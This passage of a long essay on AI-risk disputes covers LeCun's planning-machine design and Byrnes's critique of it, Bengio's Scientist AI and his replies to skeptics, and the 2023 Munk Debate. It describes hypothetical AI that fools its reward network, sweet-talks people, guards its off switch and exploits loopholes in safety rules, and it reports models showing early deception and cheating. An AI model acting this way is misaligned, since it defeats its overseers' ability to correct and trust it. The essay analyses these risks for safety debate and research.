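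Even if he is right about language models, he has shown only that dangerous AI will be built another way, perhaps later. He favors building a machine that plans its actions to reach an objective, which is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is.

### The machine LeCun wants to build

LeCun published the design in 2022 as *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Some of its parts are important for safety.

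The **world model** predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. LeCun wants it to learn mainly from video, without predicting every pixel. If a camera pans across a room, for example, nobody can predict the texture of the carpet. His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the video into a simpler description that leaves out such details, and predicts how that description will change.

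In the **cost module**, engineers hard-wire an "intrinsic cost", a single number for how bad a situation is for the machine, roughly like pain or hunger. A low battery might raise it, and the sight of happy people might lower it. A second part, the critic, learns to estimate the future intrinsic cost.

The planner proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the results, adds up the costs and looks for a sequence with a lower total. A long task requires plans within plans. To get from New York to Paris, LeCun has to get to the airport, which means catching a taxi, which means first getting out of his chair. He told Fridman that nobody knows how to train a machine to find these levels of planning for itself.

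**Guardrails** are limits that no plan may break. In a 2023 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun said engineers could hard-wire them so that the system "by construction" can't produce an output that violates them. He thought designing them was somewhat like writing laws for people and easier than others had claimed.

A guardrail, unlike a penalty, rules out an action entirely. Suppose a robot can fetch coffee in 20 seconds by a route that knocks over a child, or in 40 seconds by going round. If it loses 1 point per second and 10 points for knocking over the child, it loses 30 points on the direct route and 40 on the detour, so it knocks over the child. A guardrail removes the direct route before the planner compares scores, however much time that route would save. This solves one problem from the 2019 thread, where every penalty had to be big enough to outweigh the robot's gain.

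A guardrail doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to forbid. It will also allow a detour that endangers a child if the world model fails to predict that the child is about to crawl that way. LeCun described both problems himself when he told Fridman that a planning system can go wrong because its objective isn't the one you wanted or because its world model is inaccurate.

In 2019 LeCun said that only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms to a machine's objective. His 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, with no learning and no "external modifications", so that the machine's behavior can't drift. Perhaps he means that engineers would still change it between versions. But they would then have to switch off the old version, which returns to the original question of whether the machine would let them.

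### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued that everything else in LeCun's design depends on the cost module, and that LeCun had given it only a few vague sentences (*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023).

The paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible costs. Byrnes pointed out that all of them give the machine reasons to take control of its situation, an example of instrumental convergence. If a low battery is unpleasant and people might not recharge it, the machine has reason to sweet-talk them or go somewhere it can recharge without asking. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks the machine may not work at all without curiosity, and that a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell would create the same problem.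 Treating the machine kindly isn't enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and kindness doesn't reliably make them kind in return.

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as pleasure in human joy and praise. Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer would build one. The engineer might pay people to watch video from the robot and rate each frame for whether nearby humans look happy or are praising the robot, then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. But a robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on a heroin drip, so delirious that they thanked it constantly, might get excellent scores. The planner makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores well. It might discover that films with certain odd textures fool the frozen network into giving very high scores, and the robot would then have a reason to stop people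 from turning off the films. The critic has the same weakness, since the planner will favor any strange plan whose cost the critic underestimates.

Byrnes left open the possibility that the problem could be solved. People are sometimes kind, so he reasoned that something in the brain must produce kindness, although it might also take a human body and a human childhood. But he objected to the idea of engineering a new intelligent species and working out later whether it would care about humans. If someone proposed that, he would want everything else to stop until they had an answer.

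The detailed replies came from other readers. One pointed out that the cost module takes its input from the world model's internal description of the scene, not from raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network harder to fool, but said it would also make the examples harder to label, because people would have to rate descriptions they couldn't easily read. Another reader proposed an "altruism controller" in a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. The controller would track how far each plan served people and how far it served the machine's own power and resources, and would order a new plan when the balance looked unusual. The reader conceded that the controller might fail and that the robot might tamper with it, and also suggested adding parts to the critic to judge whether a plan showed a sound grasp of fields such as ethics, mathematics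 and physics. A commenter replied that they did not know "even vaguely" what code to write for those parts.

LeCun's general answer to such worries is that engineers make things safe by building and testing them. He told TIME that airliners became very safe after decades of careful work, and that AI safety was a hard engineering problem "we haven't even begun to solve" because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died before flying became that safe. The comparison works well for failures that engineers can survive and study, but badly for a machine that hides its faults or prevents correction.

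LeCun's guardrails answer part of Byrnes's argument. A machine with a hard limit against harming people wouldn't weigh its battery against somebody's life, even if its selfish drives were stronger than its kind ones. But somebody still has to write code that recognizes harm in the world model's predictions, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that. The machine would obey its guardrails "by construction", but the guardrails its designers wrote may not do what they intended.

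### Whether AI should have goals at all

In February 2026 Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, like idealized scientists. LeCun replied on Facebook that he completely disagreed. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but thought this was "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely imitate the people whose text they learned from. He wanted machines that could only pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails.

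Bengio calls his alternative Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the theory. Its central program estimates the probability that a statement is true, given everything in its data. Two features are meant to keep the program from developing goals. Its training data distinguishes "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so it treats a person's lies or fear of death as facts to explain rather than examples to copy. Its developers also never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers. The program should therefore predict events without preferring any of them, as a weather model does.

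The first use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. The program estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause a particular harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training has favored any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because, for the harms they consider, a predictor would usually have to call many dangerous actions safe in a coordinated pattern. If that took 20 errors, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance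 of making all 20 would be 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The errors wouldn't be independent, though, if training had produced a predictor with a hidden goal, just as a lying witness gives many false answers for one reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training rewards such a goal, so it could arise only by accident. That amounts to saying that C is small, which they argue for but don't prove. They haven't yet written the program that would separate claims from facts in the training data, and the theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

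A harder problem is that a predictor can become an agent fairly easily. If a program rates chess moves and somebody always plays the top-rated one, together they play chess. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. Bengio accepts the general point. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said he could have explained his idea better, because he had talked so much about predictors without goals when the world wants agents. He now plans to build agents by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. The July theorem doesn't cover agents built this way.

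Much of the Facebook dispute is therefore verbal. LeCun is right that a machine can't choose actions without some objective, and Bengio's agents will have one. Bengio is right that a forecast can be useful although the program behind it has no stake in the outcome, because the person who reads it supplies the purpose. His predictor does have an objective during training, which is to match the evidence, but that is different from wanting the world to be a certain way. The finished designs are surprisingly similar:

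| | LeCun's design | Bengio's design |
|---|---|---|
| What predicts results | A world model that learns mainly from video | A predictor that learns from labeled statements |
| What chooses actions | A built-in planner | Separate code, added when people want an agent |
| Where goals come from | Hard-wired costs and the task people set | The user's request and the added code |
| What blocks harm | Hard-wired guardrails | The predictor's own estimate of the harm |

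Without a task, LeCun's machine would still need to charge its battery and satisfy its curiosity, while Bengio's predictor would do nothing until someone asked it a question. If LeCun's engineers get a cost function wrong, the whole machine works toward the wrong goal. An error in Bengio's predictor should produce only a wrong answer, not one that serves a plan, provided that C really is small.

Once either design chooses actions, it has the problem Byrnes found in the cost module. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. A planner that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass, and if those plans also serve its goal best, it will choose one of them. A better planner considers more plans, so the same guardrail becomes less safe as the machine improves. Researchers can find out how serious this is without a superintelligence by testing stronger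 and stronger planners against one guardrail in a simulation and counting the harmful plans that get through.

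## Written answers to the skeptics by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Bengio has also answered the skeptics in long essays on his website. He published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023, after Hinton and others had commented on a draft. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he answered 22 questions from an imaginary colleague who sees no reason to worry. He did this partly for himself, "because I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In July 2024, after many debates with LeCun, he responded to 13 objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

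Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself and read the whole internet. Engineers already train AI systems to pursue goals, so once people know how to build superintelligence, somebody could build one whose goals leave out human well-being. Bengio calls this a "potentially rogue AI". His claim is fairly modest, since he stresses that he is not predicting that anybody will build one.

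Bengio relies more on the behavior of people than of machines to argue from what AI could do to what it will do. The 2019 thread was about well-meaning engineers who give a robot the wrong goal. Bengio thinks the simplest route to catastrophe is a person who wants to kill a great many others and tells a capable AI to do it. He also considers instrumental convergence, the reason the coffee robot guards its off switch, and competition, since companies and armies may find that their AI systems work better with more autonomy.

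### Why Bengio resisted and what changed his mind

Bengio knew the arguments for years before he acted on them. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he describes reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of AI. He understood the argument "intellectually" but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably differ so much from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Ng made a similar point in his remark about Mars.

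When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. OpenAI then released GPT-4, which was noticeably better at reasoning, though he thought the company had probably just added computing power and data. He had spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, so he had some idea of how the remaining gap in reasoning might close. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

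Bengio's change of mind was also emotional. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had read books about AI safety but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years. According to TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He believes he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think that your life's work may be destructive. He suspects other researchers do the same, and says biases probably still affect his own thinking.

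This is reason to doubt that the essays will persuade the skeptics. The essays' arguments are much like those in Russell's book, which hadn't persuaded Bengio. He was persuaded by two AI models, which LeCun and Ng could also try. But Bengio's main question was about timing, whereas LeCun's is about control, and ChatGPT provided little evidence about control.

### "It's impossible, or a long way off"

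Bengio's imaginary colleague makes the best case for this objection by comparing research to mountain climbing. Researchers often climb toward what looks like the summit, only to see a higher one behind it, so recent progress is weak evidence of how far there is to go. LeCun could point to planning at several levels, which he says nobody knows how to train. The colleague also asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers.

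Bengio replied that he "used to think exactly like this". He agreed that pieces were missing and that there might be another mountain, but said companies were spending billions to find out, and he didn't see how anyone could rule out success within a few years. By 2024 he described the necessary breakthrough as combining GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human Go players. In response to the Wright brothers comparison, he pointed out that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and that the rules on biological agents don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen. Laws and treaties can take decades, so a government that waits for the finished machine may act too late.

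In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, which Bengio relies on, Hinton gave another reason to think that machines wouldn't stop at the human level. People share knowledge mostly by talking, at a rate Bengio puts at 39 bits a second. Identical copies of a neural network can each study different material and then pool what they learn by exchanging parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sending a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years at the speed of speech, but 40 seconds over a link that carries 400 billion bits a second. Bengio thinks AI research itself could speed up similarly, because a company that had one AI as good as its best researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies.

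The existence of brains is a very strong argument against the claim that human-level AI is impossible. Hinton's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI would level off at human ability. But it doesn't help predict when machines will learn as well as people do, and fast copying doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a year. In 2023, Bengio answered the claim that human-level AI is a long way off mostly by shifting the burden of proof, asking skeptics to show that it wasn't near. Later progress supports his position better than that argument did, because he had named reasoning as the main missing piece and models have since become much better at it.

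### "Nobody would build a dangerous machine"

The FAQ states this objection as "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", which is similar to LeCun's remark about cars without brakes. A fuller version would add that customers and regulators punish unsafe products, so companies have good commercial reasons to make AI that behaves safely.

Bengio replies that people don't always realize something is dangerous, and don't always stop when they do. Scientists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Fossil fuel companies kept selling a product that damages the climate. And someone who wants to do harm won't be deterred by hearing that the machine is dangerous.

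In the 2024 essay, Bengio also explains how a safety rule can fail even when everyone means well. Engineers can't write down everything that is unacceptable, so they give the AI a goal and an approximate rule. This works if the AI can easily reach the goal without breaking the rule under any interpretation. Otherwise, it has to search harder and is likely to find an interpretation that follows the letter of the rule but not its spirit, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. For example, a hospital might tell an AI to shorten its waiting list without harming any patient. This is easy with money for more doctors, but on a fixed budget the AI might discover that patients who give up on the booking system no longer count as waiting.

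Melanie Mitchell would expect a truly intelligent system to know that the hospital didn't want this. Bengio replies that a system can know this and still do it. He points out that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines and can make one focus entirely on winning at Go. The Go example doesn't fully answer Mitchell, because her claim is about machines that understand people, and a Go program understands nothing about them.

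The objection is so sweeping that a single malicious or careless builder would refute it. But LeCun could still make the more defensible claim that careful engineers can build safe machines and will have most of the resources. Bengio hasn't refuted that claim, but he says nobody has yet shown how to build such machines. That leaves the burden of proof on LeCun, who himself says the work has hardly begun.

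### "Good AI will defeat bad AI"

If somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI, it matters a great deal whether everyone else can stop it. Skeptics argue that good people outnumber bad ones and will have AI too, so a rogue AI built in 2035 would face people who by then had AI systems nearly as capable as itself.

A small formula in the FAQ shows how important this is. Bengio asks the reader for four probabilities:

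- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if A happens, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** even then, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

chance of catastrophe ≈ A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

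The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If A is 50% and the other three are 90%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 5%. If LeCun's guardrails work so well that C drops to zero, the total only falls to 4.5%, because a malicious builder would leave the guardrails out. Raising D to 99% instead brings it down to 0.5%. The numbers are only for illustration, but if malicious use is likely, LeCun's claim about good AI matters far more than his claim about guardrails. The formula is also a little unfair to him, since D counts only "existing defensive measures" and he is thinking of defenses that AI will help to build.

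Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that their AI will behave well, and that someone might find an improved algorithm that puts one system far ahead of the others. He adds that greater numbers don't help much where attacking is easier than defending. A rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies seldom use such weapons, largely because the disease might infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted everyone dead.

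He concedes that many safe AIs of similar intelligence should help, and he wants an international organization to develop some for defense. His argument refutes LeCun's 2019 claim that the guard machine "will win every time", but it doesn't show that the attacker usually wins. That probably depends on the weapon, and the essays don't estimate how often it would happen.

### "Open release is safer"

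LeCun thinks open AI models are safer because many people can inspect and improve them, much as with open-source software. He also thinks that without them a few companies will control a technology everybody depends on. He was still defending open models in a 2026 speech at the United Nations. Belshaw (2026), who published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, understood LeCun to mean, in part, that fears about AI are being exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy the open alternatives.

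Bengio's FAQ quotes Hinton's retort: "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" LeCun has replied to such comparisons that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. He has a point, because the comparison assumes that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which is what Hinton needs to show.

Bengio has a better argument, which is that an open release can't be undone if a future model turns out to be dangerous. He accepts that open release may well do more good than harm for now, since it lets university researchers study safety. But a company can fix a flaw discovered in its closed model, while nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

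This refutes the claim that openness is always safer, but it doesn't answer LeCun's worry about power, which Bengio shares. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio lists three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Keeping powerful models secret makes chaos less likely but concentration of power more likely. He would give outsiders seats on the companies' boards and let trusted researchers examine the code under supervision. LeCun could fairly ask whether a few very rich companies would accept such oversight for long.

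### "It distracts from present harms"

Ng made this objection in *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*, a June 2023 letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He argued that time regulators spend on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself is time they don't spend on data privacy, transparency or antitrust. The objection is substantive because lawmakers' time is limited.

Bengio answers that people don't normally ask each other to stop discussing climate change because child labor also needs attention, or to ignore future sea level rise because there are already droughts. He also argues that present and future harms from AI need much the same remedies, such as audits and public oversight. In 2023 he thought talk of extinction was doing more to advance regulation of present harms than any earlier effort had, citing statements by US President Joe Biden and British Prime Minister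 Rishi Sunak.

Bengio is right that the two concerns needn't compete, but a couple of politicians' statements can't settle whether they do compete in newspapers and parliaments. He also says he would understand the request to keep quiet if the people making it had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, so this objection depends at least partly on the others.

### Who has to prove what

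The remaining objection is that the evidence is too thin to act on. Hadshar's 2023 review found it inconclusive, and nobody has a model of AI's future comparable to a climate model. A scientist who accepted every alarming story without better evidence would waste a lot of time. Some skeptics also compare the warnings to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

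Bengio agrees that there are no reliable numbers, but cites a December 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for extinction-level harm was 5%, which he doesn't consider tiny. He trusts such figures "to some extent", about as far as economists' long-term predictions, and doesn't think policy should rest on them alone. He also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain", and argues that when a danger is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to investigate the details.

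Bengio's general answer to most objections is that, with so much at stake, people should have "very strong evidence" before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He said much the same about LeCun in November 2023, when he told Business Insider (*The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI*, 2023) that "he doesn't know — nobody knows". By May 2026 he was saying that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was "not acceptable to me", according to a summary of an interview with him (80000_Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 2026).

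The physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had the same disagreement in 1939, as Bengio recounts. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's rule is good for deciding what to publish as established science, and Szilard's for deciding what to prepare for. So LeCun can be right that nobody has demonstrated the danger while Bengio is right that people should prepare for it.

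In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) writes that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. Among the machine learning skeptics, LeCun plainly thinks it is negligible. Ng's Mars comparison fits neither description, because his complaint was about timing.

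The evidence Bengio needs also depends on what he is proposing. Extinction would be so much worse than spending more on safety research that even a small probability of it justifies the spending. Restricting open models is harder to justify this way, because LeCun expects that to cause a catastrophe too, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". Bengio told Business Insider that concentrated power was his "number two problem". When each policy might lead to disaster, "better safe than sorry" doesn't tell you which one to choose. You have to estimate how likely and how bad each disaster would be, and the demand for strong evidence was a way to avoid doing that.

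The evidence for AI risk has improved since 2023. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research for governments. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Some of the most advanced models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation. Skeptics can no longer say the warnings lack evidence, though an AI that cheats on a test is still far from one that could overthrow humanity.

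### What the skeptics wrote back

LeCun, Ng and Melanie Mitchell do not appear to have published a point-by-point answer to any of these essays. LeCun came closest in October 2023, in a Facebook thread of more than 150 comments. He had called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted AI's power and reliability to speak up. Bengio replied that nobody knew how to design powerful AI that was safe, that safety needed major investment, and that open-sourcing such systems was like handing out dangerous weapons. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, LeCun answered that researchers should design AI for safety instead of imagining catastrophes, that plenty of money was already going into making it safe and reliable, and that AI wasn't a weapon.

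These answers are substantive, but they respond to a short comment and don't address malicious builders, attacks that are easier to carry out than to defend against, or the search for loopholes in a safety rule. Around the same time, LeCun wrote to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. Like Ng's charge of regulatory capture, this concerns who benefits from the warnings, not whether they are true. LeCun's February 2026 post against AI without goals engages more closely with Bengio's thinking, but it addresses Bengio's remedy, Scientist AI, rather than his reasons for worrying.

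Ng's newsletter summarized Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in two sentences. In his letter in the same issue, Ng wrote that he didn't understand how AI could lead to human extinction, and he didn't mention the essay. The summary also repeated a BBC report that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, which Bengio denies having said. Ng did promise to consult people who were worried. In January 2025 he and Bengio were on a panel together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* reported that Ng dismissed the idea that AI would escape control and called AI a tool. The panelists looked for common ground toward the end, but clear differences remained, according to Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025).

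Mitchell's best-known response to Bengio came in a live debate. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* remembers her calling the risk "ungrounded speculation" and pointing out that past fears had been overblown. Bengio could reply that some past warnings, such as those about the climate, were not overblown.

The lack of a written reply from the skeptics makes the essays hard to judge as attempts at persuasion, because nobody can see which step LeCun or Ng would reject after reading Bengio's defense of it. The skeptics may still have an answer. They may not have read the essays closely, or may think they dealt with the main points in 2019.

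The essays' effect on other readers is just as unclear, because nobody appears to have measured it. On the forum LessWrong, where many people were already worried, a commenter on the post *Yoshua Bengio* who already agreed with him was glad to see him taking the subject seriously, and recalled him once saying that AI was still very far from such concerns. The Effective Altruism Forum writer jai quotes LeCun as saying that the people terrified of AI are rarely the ones who build it. The essays did at least weaken that argument, because two of the field's founders wrote them.

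Bengio came close to testing whether his FAQ changes readers' minds. It asks them to fill in the four probabilities before they read his answers and again afterward. He mentions responses from AI researchers he consulted, but he seems not to have published any before-and-after comparison. An experimenter could give the FAQ to some randomly chosen machine learning researchers and an unrelated article to others, then see which of the four probabilities changed and whether the change lasted.

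Bengio's view has changed again since then, and in January 2026 he said he had become more hopeful "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He now thinks it is possible to build AI with no hidden goals, which brings him somewhat closer to LeCun's belief that good design can make AI safe. He credits his own research for the change rather than anything the skeptics said to him.

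## The 2023 Munk Debate and its audience vote

The live debate in which Melanie Mitchell answered Bengio took place on June 22, 2023, at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Munk Debates is a Canadian series of public debates on big global issues. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI research earlier that year. LeCun, then at Meta, argued against it with Mitchell.

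Mitchell had previously debated Stuart Russell on the series' podcast in February 2021, about whether "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of our time, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced. She already argued then that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*.

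In Toronto, each speaker had six minutes to open and three to rebut the others. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four speakers just before they went on stage, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts.

### Tegmark, LeCun and Bengio

Tegmark spoke first, arguing that the damage a technology can do has grown steadily, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He thought LeCun's approach of building, testing and refining worked for weaker technologies but wouldn't work for superhuman AI, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording.

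He told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. It could relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, somebody could order an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible, or AI could outcompete us even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. In the third case, companies run by AI would beat those run by humans, and armies with AI generals would beat those without, until humans were no longer in control or needed.

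Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained on the podcast MLST that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. Competition is a partial mechanism because it leads to a loss of control, but Tegmark said less about how people would then die.

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem", and made his usual comparison with aircraft. He expected engineers to start with a machine about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved, and only then build a cleverer one. On stage he also outlined objective-driven AI. If safe AI turned out to be impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which looked promising until people gave them up as too dangerous. This is a real example of restraint, but nobody stood to dominate an industry or win a war by building a nuclear-powered car.

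Bengio mainly warned, as in his essays, about what people might do with AI. He told Griffiths that once powerful AI is easy to get, "it's almost certain that there will be people with malicious intentions" or a poor grasp of the technology who give it disastrous instructions. He also argued for instrumental convergence. He didn't know when such AI would arrive, but thought it was time to start preparing "whether it's three years or 30 years".

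### Mitchell's case

Mitchell took the possible disasters one at a time. She first repeated the argument she had used against Russell, that a machine smarter than humans in every way would see that people who ask it to fix climate change don't want to go extinct. The other side replied that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, since a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. That reply answers her belief that such a machine would also care about people, but not her narrower point that it wouldn't destroy them by misreading their orders.

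She then turned to people who might use AI to destroy humanity. Terrorists can already find out how to make weapons online, she said, and any attack would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She told Griffiths that the bad actor scenario was "the only plausible one" her opponents had, but she didn't believe AI would give anyone a uniquely powerful way to carry it out. Her point about online information is rather weak, since most people who find instructions for a weapon couldn't follow them, and a capable AI might help them. Her point about institutions and technology is better, at least for extinction, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people.

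Mitchell complained more broadly that nobody had scientific evidence for these claims. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also thought that superintelligent machines were coming, and they were wrong. Tegmark thought experts had been wrong in both directions. He told Griffiths that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought machines would take decades to master language.

Mitchell was at her best when she challenged a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. A person had typed everything in and had suggested hiring a worker. This doesn't tell us much about later systems, but it was a fair warning to an audience that had probably heard the story without the details.

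Both sides also compared AI to medicine. Mitchell likened restricting AI over unfounded fears to halting vaccines over unfounded fears. Tegmark pointed out that drug companies must show a new medicine is safe before selling it, and he wanted the same rule for powerful AI. His comparison is better, since people can trust vaccines because companies had to test them first.

### How soon and how likely

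LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team but contradicted each other on whether superhuman AI is near. The table follows the summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* by Karl von Wendt, who does outreach on AI risk. Some details come from Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's cost module, who also watched the debate.

| | When AI might match or exceed humans | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
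|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Over 10% |
| Bengio | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | No figure reported |
| LeCun | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, but not with language models | About that of an asteroid wiping us out |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | Negligible, but she declined to give a number |

Either skeptic could be right about the resolution independently, but their arguments don't combine well. According to Byrnes, Mitchell thought LeCun's research program would fail. If she is right about that, and he is right that human-level AI may be only 5 to 20 years away, then somebody else will build it another way, without his guardrails, which is close to what Bengio fears. LeCun told Griffiths that scaled-up chatbots would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they reached human level, but he didn't believe they would, and he bet that they would disappear within five years.

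Von Wendt's post at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments. His figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, who train AI systems with rewards. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety. The two probabilities can be very different. For example, if there is a 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is only 3%.

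Von Wendt recalled that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. That would make Tegmark's estimate for AI at least ten million times LeCun's. LeCun may have meant the asteroid only as a figure of speech. Taken literally, the comparison is very hard to reconcile with what he told Griffiths about his own solution to the safety problem, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." An untested design alone can't justify an estimate of 1 in 100 million. He would also need to be almost certain that people would notice if it failed, and that every one of them would then stop.

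### How the two sides talked past each other

Within a week Byrnes had written an analysis of the debate. He thought AI did pose an existential risk, but much of his analysis was about confusions on both sides:

1. **Whether to count the solution.** LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city. An outsider may conclude that they aren't much of a problem, but the fire chief thinks about them constantly.
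2. **When, and with what technology.** The resolution named no date and no type of AI, yet everyone argued about how soon it would come and whether language models would get there. If astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.
3. **Associations.** Both sides made real arguments in ways that also encouraged the audience to feel good or bad about AI in general. Byrnes thought this was probably a good way to win a debate and a bad way to find the truth.
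4. **What to do about it.** The speakers kept switching from whether the risk exists to which policies would be good. Someone can think alcoholism is a serious problem and still oppose Prohibition. Byrnes himself thought AI was a very big risk and was mildly against a proposed ban on large training runs.
5. **What deserves attention.** Mitchell called talk of existential risk a distraction from present harms. Byrnes replied that this took for granted that the resolution was false, which was what she had to show.

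Byrnes didn't think the confusion over solutions did much damage, but it makes the audience's vote hard to interpret. Someone who agreed with everything LeCun said could have voted for the resolution, reasoning that a danger engineers expect to overcome is still a danger. Tegmark encouraged this reasoning in his closing statement by arguing that a yes vote required only a chance of disaster above zero.

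Byrnes also complained that Bengio nearly conceded that people should worry only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. Bengio had told Griffiths that he would be worried even if it were 20 years off, so if he gave that impression on stage, it didn't reflect his view.

### What might change the skeptics' minds

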